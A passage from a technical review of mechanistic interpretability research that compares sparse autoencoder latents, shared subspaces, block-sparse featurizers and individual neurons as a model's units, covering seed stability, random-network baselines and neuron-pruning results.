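The tests covered two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, with three training runs for each type of SAE. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with a baseline, and were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The paper presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The evidence supports this narrower criticism, since a high score means little until we know what a suitable random baseline would get.

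### Stability on a random network

If explanation scores can't distinguish trained networks from random ones, another measure, such as stability, might. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) retrain an SAE many times with new random seeds and check whether each latent reappears. A latent counts as reappearing if the new dictionary contains one whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. In their main tests on GPT-2, about half of the features were stable and a tenth were unstable.

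They then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, and unstable features dominated across a wide range of cosine thresholds. The latents could still get high detection scores, so no one could have told from the explanations alone that the network was untrained. With only one random network for comparison, the formal test can't give a p-value below 0.5, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to the particular random weights drawn.

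This is a good reply to the claim that SAEs find much the same thing in any network. The trained and untrained networks had the same architecture and SAE setup, and both processed text, so neither the method alone nor the text alone can explain why so many features recur in the trained network. Training must have changed the activations in a way that leads separate SAEs to many of the same directions.

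The result is puzzling because, if the latents of a random network mostly stand for single tokens and each token has a fixed vector, we might expect those latents to reappear across runs too. The reason may be that these dictionaries had 16,384 latents for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each run had to leave out or combine many tokens and may have done so differently. If so, wider dictionaries could be more stable even on a random network, which would shrink the contrast with the trained one. Training dictionaries of several widths on random networks would test this.

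Even stable features could reflect the training text. One stable feature in GPT-2 responds to the phrase "no longer" and similar negations. A model that predicts English well has to register this phrase somehow, and the phrase is common enough for every SAE to find, but this doesn't show that the model has a variable for it that later layers use. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained all their SAEs on the same text in the same order, so the features that recurred may depend partly on that text.

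A fully random network is a poor null model for this suspicion because it has learned nothing about the text. Heap and colleagues' version with trained embeddings and random layers would be a stricter test, since the embeddings contain some of the text's statistics. If the stable features were absent there too, the later layers would have to be responsible for them, though the model might still not use them.

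## The view that subspaces belong to the model and single directions do not

A latent that fails to return after retraining may never have represented anything in the model, or the new SAE may describe the same part of activation space with different directions. On the geometric view, the second case is common because many concepts occupy a plane or a larger subspace, which an SAE can cover with many different sets of directions.

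The days of the week are a standard example. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days and months in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use such circles to compute which day falls a given number of days after another. A circle is two-dimensional, so no single direction can give a day's position on it.

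### One circle, two dictionaries

Suppose the activations for a concept are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, centred on the origin. One dictionary has directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The first reconstructs the point at 30 degrees with its 0-degree latent at strength 1.15 and its 120-degree latent at 0.58. The second uses its 60-degree latent at 1.15 and its 300-degree latent at 0.58. Both reconstructions are exact, and each uses two active latents with a total activity of 1.73.

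The second dictionary is the first rotated by 60 degrees, so the two perform equally well over the whole circle. Neither an L1 penalty nor a TopK rule favors either one during training. But the best match for any direction has a cosine of only 0.5, so at the usual threshold of 0.7 the two dictionaries share no latents.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves a general version for linear autoencoders. If the columns of W are perpendicular directions of length 1 and Q is any rotation, then W′ = WQ gives

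$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top ,$$

so both dictionaries reconstruct every input identically. A probe that reads all the latents works equally well on either, but a probe that reads one latent may not.

Adding a sparsity requirement, which the linear case lacks, doesn't help with the circle. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition behind the realists' uniqueness theorem fails once two latents can be active together.

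The example depends on the activations being evenly spread. If they sat at seven points, one for each day, a dictionary with one latent per day would need only one active latent at a time, and different runs might well agree on it. Two dictionaries can also differ only to a limited extent in a plane. With four evenly spaced directions, no point is more than 45 degrees from the nearest one (a cosine of 0.71), so two such dictionaries would always count as matching.

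### How SAEs represent curved concepts

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues extend the linear representation hypothesis to such cases. They model an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, which are low-dimensional shapes that can be curved. The original hypothesis is the special case in which every shape is a straight ray. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the days form a circle, the years a helix and the colours a bowl-shaped surface.

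In their terms, an SAE captures a manifold if one small group of latents reconstructs every point on it, and the group has no more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions. Otherwise the latents tile the manifold, each covering a region. Tiling takes two forms. In shattering, the regions barely overlap, so different latents are active on different parts of the manifold. In dilution, many latents overlap everywhere, and no small group accounts for the manifold's shape.

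Under their theorem, a dictionary captures a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace if k of its directions span that subspace, reconstruction is accurate, and every two directions in the dictionary have an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1). For a plane, the limit is 1/3. The theorem applies to an idealized procedure that searches for the best latents for each input and can give them negative values. Most SAEs can't use negative values, so they need at least three directions to cover a circle around the origin. Among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, so the theorem doesn't cover these SAEs in this case.

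Bhalla and colleagues tested how well SAEs capture shapes, using synthetic data with 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions and four shapes present in each data point. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best at an intermediate sparsity level. Unrelated shapes shared latents when k was too low, and dilution occurred when k was too high.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the most useful one, and measured how much of the variation the group explained. The explained variation kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so these SAEs were diluting the manifolds. In the manifold for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

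This could explain why dictionaries are unstable, since there are many ways to tile the same surface. Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea by comparing different SAEs in three ways. The decoder directions agreed weakly, activations on random data agreed only slightly better, and activations on the points of a single manifold agreed strongly. The geometric view predicts this strong agreement, but it is also partly a consequence of good reconstruction, because any SAE that reproduces a curve accurately must have activations that change with position along it. The comparison also mixed different types of SAE, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed.

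They offer a similar explanation for why steering a model (changing its behaviour by adding a direction to its activations) often works badly with single latents. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Adding Thursday's direction at full strength to Wednesday's activation gives a point whose angle is halfway between the two days, but which is 1.8 from the centre. Adding more of Thursday's direction brings the angle closer to Thursday's but moves the point further off the circle. When Bhalla and colleagues instead moved activations along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the curve matters for the model's behaviour. The experiment doesn't show whether leaving the curve is the main reason single latents steer badly.

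If a concept is spread over many latents, researchers need a way to find the group. Grouping latents by similar decoder directions works poorly, because latents for different parts of the same surface can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together or exclude each other. It recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. They regard this method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

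### Unstable latents in a recurring region

Gerasimov and colleagues checked whether the unstable features in their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries lie in a shared region. They measured how widely the decoder directions spread using effective rank, which equals n if the directions cover n dimensions evenly and is lower if a few dimensions dominate. In samples of equal size, the effective rank was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable features, depending on how strictly they defined "unstable", and about 80% for stable features.

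The region also recurred across dictionaries, since the main dimensions of the unstable features in one dictionary accounted well for the unstable features in the others. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable features from their directions in one dictionary did almost as well on another. Its F1 score, which combines how many of the unstable features it finds with how often its "unstable" labels are right, was about 0.7. Labelling every feature unstable would score roughly 0.2.

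But this region has far more dimensions than the circle in the example. Its effective rank is about 450 to 500, and even a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59 percent of the variance of the directions on average. The region could also recur simply because all 96 SAEs reconstructed the same activations, which vary more in some dimensions than in others. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations would be a useful baseline, since they would occupy the same region every time. Many unstable features respond to word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, and these are not obvious candidates for points on a smooth surface.

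Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data to show that a shared subspace can cause instability. The data had 100 features in 32 dimensions, and each data point was the sum of eight features. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. When they trained TopK SAEs with different seeds, the 80 features reappeared almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The latents for the planar features still overlapped between runs more than expected by chance.

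However, a free choice of axes within the plane can't be the whole explanation. If each dictionary had 20 randomly chosen directions in the plane, a given direction would lack a match above 0.7 only about 0.3 percent of the time, so many of the learned latents must have pointed partly out of the plane. Only a few latents are needed to cover a plane, so the others may have been correcting errors elsewhere.

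The individual directions were not arbitrary in this case either, since the data contained 20 of them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by taking data points with one active unstable latent, subtracting what the other latents explained, and sorting the remainders into 20 clusters. The method requires knowing the number of planar features, and it did not lead to a better SAE. But the partial recovery shows that an SAE can fail to find individual directions that exist, so instability alone is not evidence that only the subspace is real.

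Instability appears to have several causes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 47 of the 50 most important latents in a GPT-2 dictionary did not recur in other runs. Each run had covered the direction of greatest variance with a different set of latents pointing partly along it. When that direction was removed from the SAE's input, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 recurred across the models tested. This is also a kind of tiling, but one dominant direction caused it rather than a curved concept.

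*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for recurring subspaces in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, and did not find them for the motifs it tested. For each motif, it grouped up to eight latents in each dictionary by how closely their activations matched those of a reference latent, then compared the subspaces that the groups spanned. The scores were low, even though the measure gave a perfect score to a subspace and a rotated copy of it and so could have detected a shared subspace. The study did not vary the group size or the correlation threshold, so another way of grouping the latents might still reveal shared subspaces.

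Gerasimov and colleagues present shared subspaces as one mechanism that can produce unstable features, but say their results do not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

### Learning blocks instead of directions

If the subspace is the real unit, a dictionary could consist of subspaces. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose block-sparse featurizers, which divide the latents into small blocks and activate a whole block at a time. One version works like a TopK SAE but keeps the k blocks with the largest activation vectors. Values within a block can be negative. If D is the matrix of a block's directions and z is its activation vector, its contribution to the reconstruction is

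$$zD = (zQ^\top)(QD)$$

for any rotation Q. Rotating the directions changes neither the contribution nor the length of z, so the choice of axes no longer affects anything. The length of z gives the strength of the concept, and the position within the block gives the variant, such as which colour or which orientation.

On synthetic sums of known shapes, single blocks explained 93 to 97 percent of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53 percent for a TopK SAE. Block-sparse featurizers assume this kind of data, so the result mainly shows that the method works when its assumption is true.

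Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each method needs to describe real activations at a set accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label covers several latents. Choosing 8 of 4,096 blocks takes about 81 bits, while choosing 24 of 12,288 separate latents takes about 247. But larger blocks need more numbers to describe positions inside them, so there is a best size. On the image model DINOv3, the best size was two to four dimensions for the main design and one to three for another. Fel and colleagues warn that nearby sizes do almost as well, and they are more confident that blocks help in general than that any particular size is best.

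They also conclude that DINOv3's concepts are about three-dimensional on average, because blocks with 16 available dimensions had a mean stable rank of about three. This estimate depends a good deal on the measure used. Stable rank gives most weight to the strongest dimension. By effective rank, the same blocks used about ten of their 16 dimensions in two of the three designs.

Some individual blocks are convincing. In rendered scenes where Fel and colleagues controlled the sun's position, one block's strength tracked how much light reached the object, whatever the object was. In an image generator, moving within a block for pretzels produced different kinds of pretzel. But these are all vision models, and Fel and colleagues suspect the same method would not suit language if applied directly.

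### Does the ambiguity go away?

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested whether blocks themselves recur across training runs. Their synthetic data had 128 features, half straight lines and half curved shapes, with four present in each data point. They trained ten featurizers that differed only in the seed, each with 256 three-dimensional blocks. The conditions were favourable because the block size and the number of active blocks suited the data.

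For lines, spheres, helices and tori (doughnut-shaped surfaces), a single block nearly always recovered the feature. Recovery of the other shapes varied by seed. Every feature had a block to itself in at least one of the ten runs, so none was impossible to learn. In other runs, the same feature was sometimes split between two blocks, and sometimes even eight blocks failed to recover it. On average, the best single block explained 77 percent of the variance in a feature's contribution. An SAE of the same size explained 36 percent with single latents and 65 percent after grouping them.

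When two blocks split a shape, they usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent splitting, and with eight active blocks instead of four, every feature was split. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced splitting by making overlapping blocks compete for each data point, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 percent on a harder dataset where features tended to occur together. In DINOv3 and CLIP, another image model, they found most features split among several blocks.

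Block size is also a choice. A three-dimensional block can absorb up to three unrelated lines, and this happened in their tests. They tried four versions that mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions so that each feature could have a block of the right size, but all four failed. Features ended up in blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there.

With larger units, the choice of axes inside a block no longer matters, but the researcher still chooses the block size, and chance still affects which dimensions are grouped together. The synthetic results suggest that this remaining ambiguity is smaller than the ambiguity over axes, at least when concepts really are low-dimensional shapes. Larger blocks are not always better, since a single block containing the whole activation space would recur perfectly but explain nothing.

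Proponents of the geometric view also have to explain why axes inside a subspace sometimes seem to matter in the network's computation. In InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, Fel and colleagues found one block that covers curves at every orientation, whereas an SAE has a separate latent for each narrow range of orientations. They call the SAE's division an artifact of the method. But InceptionV1's own neurons also divide orientation into narrow ranges, and its later layers receive those neurons' outputs.

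## The view that neurons are the model's own units

The basic case for taking neurons as a model's own units is that they come with the network, so two researchers who open the same model find the same ones. InceptionV1's curve neurons, for example, respond to narrow ranges of orientation whatever method anyone later applies to the network. A latent or a block comes from a second model and is influenced by that model's seed, width, objective and training text. Neurons also take part in the network's computation, whereas a latent for blue squares might exist only in the analysis.

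Researchers knew this, but they turned to dictionary learning because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of a small language model on a 14-point scale, the median neuron scored 0. In 2026, several groups argued that the neurons of current language models are far easier to interpret.

### How a gated neuron works

These neurons sit in a language model's MLP layers, which alternate with its attention layers. In models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, each neuron has three weight vectors: a gate vector g, an "up" vector u and an output vector w. Given a vector x from the residual stream, which the model first rescales, the neuron's activation is

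$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and the neuron adds a·w to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative. The gate therefore determines whether the neuron is active, and the up vector determines the sign. If g·x = 3 and u·x = −2, the activation is about −5.7. If g·x = −3 instead, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only 0.3.

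A gated neuron can push the residual stream in two opposite directions, and researchers often interpret its positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Because the neuron's output vector w is the same in every context, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, and tests such vectors as detectors and auditing aids.

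SiLU and the multiplication act on each neuron separately, as ReLU does, so rotating the neuron axes would give a different network. Reordering the neurons, or flipping the signs of u and w together, leaves each neuron's contribution a·w unchanged. Realists need a theorem about the data to show that a dictionary is unique in this way.

### Circuits made of neurons

The sum of these contributions, the MLP output, has no such special axes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier studies made neurons look worse than they are by comparing SAE latents with the coordinates of this output instead of with the neurons' activations.

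Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour. Their main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B continues "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They measured the margin m by which the model prefers the correct verb form. To test a circuit C, they replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average, and computed

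$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where m(∅) is the margin when they replaced every unit. If the full model's margin were 4.0, the circuit's 3.8 and the empty circuit's 0.2, faithfulness would be 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, replacing the circuit and keeping everything else, which should destroy the behaviour.

About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP output had to be about 100 times as large as circuits built from neurons. Neurons also leave nothing out, while an SAE circuit may need an extra unit for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

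However, neurons matched SAE latents with only one method of choosing the circuit. Integrated gradients, the usual method for estimating how much each unit matters, gave neuron circuits that were somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations while estimating each unit's effect. So although neurons are part of the network itself, the researcher's choice of method still affects which of them count as part of the circuit.

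Verb agreement is also a simple behaviour, and the test sentences followed four templates. A second, more complex task was to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Here small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

### Rereading the evidence for superposition

Cammarata makes the boldest claims in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay. Cammarata had worked with Olah on the early evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 and now thinks they misread it. In their best-known circuit, a car signal seemed to spread over neurons for dogs. If the network were storing the signal there, later neurons should read it back out, but Cammarata finds none that do. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata also found a simpler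 explanation for the famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts: it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

New networks provide better evidence than these reinterpretations. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with an improved architecture, at the same size and on the same data, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for them. Under superposition, we would expect a network short of neurons to start combining unrelated features instead.

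Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Many of the remaining oddities come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

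The 90 percent figure is imprecise, as Cammarata acknowledges. It depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. It also seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it often fires just before the word "boat", a pattern that didn't show up in a tool limited to the preceding text. This explanation may well be correct, but someone who looks long enough can find a connection between almost any two things. The figure would be more trustworthy if it came from auditors who didn't know whether they were looking at a neuron or a random direction.

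Other researchers were less enthusiastic about the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work.

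Even if superposition was the wrong diagnosis, neurons need not be the right units. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons. For example, a network might keep all its features at right angles, but along directions that don't line up with its neurons. The case for neurons must therefore rest more on how they behave in language models than on mistakes in interpreting InceptionV1.

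### How many neurons a token needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supply measurements for the claims about language models. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few separate groups of neurons called "experts". In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8 percent) and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9 percent. From a starting loss of 2 nats per token, that increase would mean the model gave the correct next token about 6 percent less probability on average.

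This kind of result depends heavily on the choice of axes. After a random rotation of those 4,096 axes, the largest 320 coordinates would hold only about 38 percent of an activation vector's squared length, so the same pruning would discard most of the activity. But some of the sparsity may come from the design of gated neurons rather than from learning. These neurons multiply two numbers, which produces many small values and a few large ones even when the weights are random. Testing a randomized network, as the sceptics did, would show how much of the sparsity comes from the design.

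Tigges and colleagues pruned only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. However, the number of neurons needed for each token rose.

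| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This makes it less likely that anyone could follow a large model's computation neuron by neuron. It doesn't show that neurons are the wrong units, since a larger model has more layers and presumably does more with each token. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for a single token. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active latents at the layer they were trained on, although their reconstructions were also far from complete.

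The replication also qualifies the original figure. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert's neurons, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8 to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12 percent for the same loss.

Expert neurons also look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm, rather than the router, sorted the tokens, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group had not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

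### One neuron, several descriptions

Choosing neurons as the units leaves open how to describe each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron helps the model name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looks only at the texts that activate it sees two unrelated subjects, but in both cases the neuron adds support for the word "John" to the residual stream. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

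*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) judges neurons by what they contribute instead of by what activates them. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is compatible with the older finding that many neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because that finding concerns what activates a neuron, not what it contributes. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) makes the same distinction for vision models. It evaluates descriptions of what activates a neuron and notes that descriptions of the neuron's effect on the output need different tests.

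Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a linear map that translates a direction inside the model into words. The map is an average over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and that their improved version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. So another lens could give a somewhat different reading of the same neuron.

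For each neuron, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons it affects, then group these patterns into "modes". A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. Clustering can produce a few distinct groups from almost any data, so Tigges and colleagues also set up baselines that replace the neurons with random directions.

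They then had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons and tested the descriptions in three ways. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is lenient, since even a description as vague as "places in America" would separate most passages about Colorado from random ones. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its activations with values predicted from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens, which is hard to do with a wrong idea of what a neuron responds to.

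The last two tests are better evidence than the explanation scores that failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones. These tests mostly concern strong activations. That focus is justified, because Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their effect in roughly the top and bottom 3 percent of their range. But the descriptions are less informative about the rest of the range.

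The choice of text matters for neurons too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Cammarata and Tigges, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should hold up on unfamiliar inputs, such as gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that looks like a Colorado neuron on ordinary text might do something else on these inputs. Testing a neuron on new text can show that its description is poor but doesn't change its weights, whereas retraining an SAE on new text may change its latents.

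The verdict on a neuron can also depend on the standard used. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several that researchers use: whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, detects one concept reliably, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or resists being split into smaller parts. The "John" neuron does badly on the coherence of its inputs but well on playing a single causal role.

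### Combinations of neurons and the residual stream

Some of what a model represents is spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They still consider such facts readable, because the neurons generally stood for related concepts. Representing the weekdays as a circle also takes more than one neuron. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata, too, considers it an open question how important combinations of neurons are.

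Some evidence also favors combinations of neurons over individual neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that principal components explain AlexNet more completely than neurons do, and that the explanations are easier to understand. Principal components have an advantage in completeness because no equally large set of directions captures more variance. Their advantage in interpretability is harder for proponents of neurons to explain, though AlexNet is old and may have the kind of flaws that Cammarata blames for InceptionV1's messy layers.

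The residual stream, where researchers train many SAEs, has no neurons. Proponents can reply that much of its content comes from neurons, and that each neuron's output has a fixed direction. Shone and Dunlap moved these outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The output vectors might therefore serve as a dictionary for the residual stream that requires no training.

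But the residual stream also contains the token embeddings and the outputs of attention heads, and later layers receive only the total. Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons that write into 4,096 dimensions, so infinitely many combinations of activations would add the same vector to the stream. A list of the neurons that wrote to the residual stream explains where its content came from, but later layers may divide that content up differently.

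## Do the same features return when only the random seed changes?

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. Retraining it with a new seed is the mildest test of whether its features depend on the method, because the model, text, width and training objective stay the same. If a latent does not reappear, the original SAE learned it partly by chance.

### Nine dictionaries for one layer

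Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the first eight billion tokens of the model's own training text, in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then matched latents across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30 percent.

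The matching rule made little difference because the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbor. The pairs were either nearly identical or had little in common.

With seven more SAEs, making nine in all, about 35 percent of the latents in a dictionary still had no shared counterpart in any of the other eight. This tells us something that a single comparison can't. If every latent had the same 42 percent chance of a match in each comparison, the share with no match in eight would be

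$$0.58^8 \approx 0.013,$$

or about 1 percent. So latents must differ greatly in how readily they return. If 35 percent almost never do, the other 65 percent must return about 65 percent of the time on average to give an overall figure of 42 percent.

Training more SAEs would probably still leave some latents without a match. As Paulo and Belrose added SAEs, the share of latents found in only one of them fell slowly, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that keeps falling.

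Latents that appeared in more dictionaries had better automatic explanations on average, but some that appeared in only one also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. The latent matched to it in another dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE will therefore miss some features that people could easily name.

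### Average agreement

Song and colleagues are more optimistic that retraining finds the same features. They trained seven types of SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, using three seeds for each setting. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. The best TopK setting had a PW-MCC of 0.82, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. TopK also did best on Gemma-2-2B, at 0.79.

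As in their simulations, agreement between runs rose with how often a latent was active.

| Activations per million tokens | Matched pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Frequency is still a poor predictor of whether any one latent will return. The standard deviation is about 0.3 in each of the two rarest groups, so many rare latents return almost unchanged while others are lost. The trend may also be somewhat exaggerated, because Song and colleagues generally assign each pair the lower of its two frequencies, and this minimum tends to be lower for two unrelated latents than for two copies of the same latent.

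They also checked whether similar directions represent similar concepts. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent in a matched pair and rated the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.11, 4.1 for those between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.3 for those above 0.58. The top range contains 83 percent of all pairs, so we can't tell from these averages whether 0.7 is a good threshold.

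Latents with low similarity can still represent the same concept. In one pair from the middle of the five similarity ranges, both latents responded to the word "yellow", and the pair was rated 9. A rule that compares only directions would count this feature as lost.

### Ninety-six dictionaries

Estimating how often an individual latent returns takes many training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained on one billion tokens.

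At the usual threshold of 0.7, the average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other dictionaries. But 52 percent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the others, and 10 percent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 percent. These two groups are clear here but were only faintly visible in the nine Pythia dictionaries, although the unstable group is much smaller.

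Stable and unstable features also differ in content. Among features with good explanations, the word "substring" appears in 39 percent of explanations for unstable features and 11 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4 percent for unstable features and 32 percent for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88 percent accuracy. So changing the seed mostly affects which details of spelling get a latent, and much less often which phrases or grammatical constructions do.

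Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by removing them from the SAE's reconstruction and measuring the effect on explained variance and on GPT-2's next-token predictions. Stable features were active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 percent, so to compensate they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did little harm, while removing the stable ones did much more.

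This is good evidence that the seed has little influence on most of what a dictionary captures. However, stable features more often have very strong activations, and reconstruction error grows with the square of what is missing, so some of the gap may come from activation strength rather than stability. The test also averages over ordinary text, so a feature that matters only in a rare situation would hardly affect the result, even if that situation is important.

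Stability also depends on the type of SAE. The SAEs in the table all have 16,384 latents and were trained on the same layer of GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
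| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
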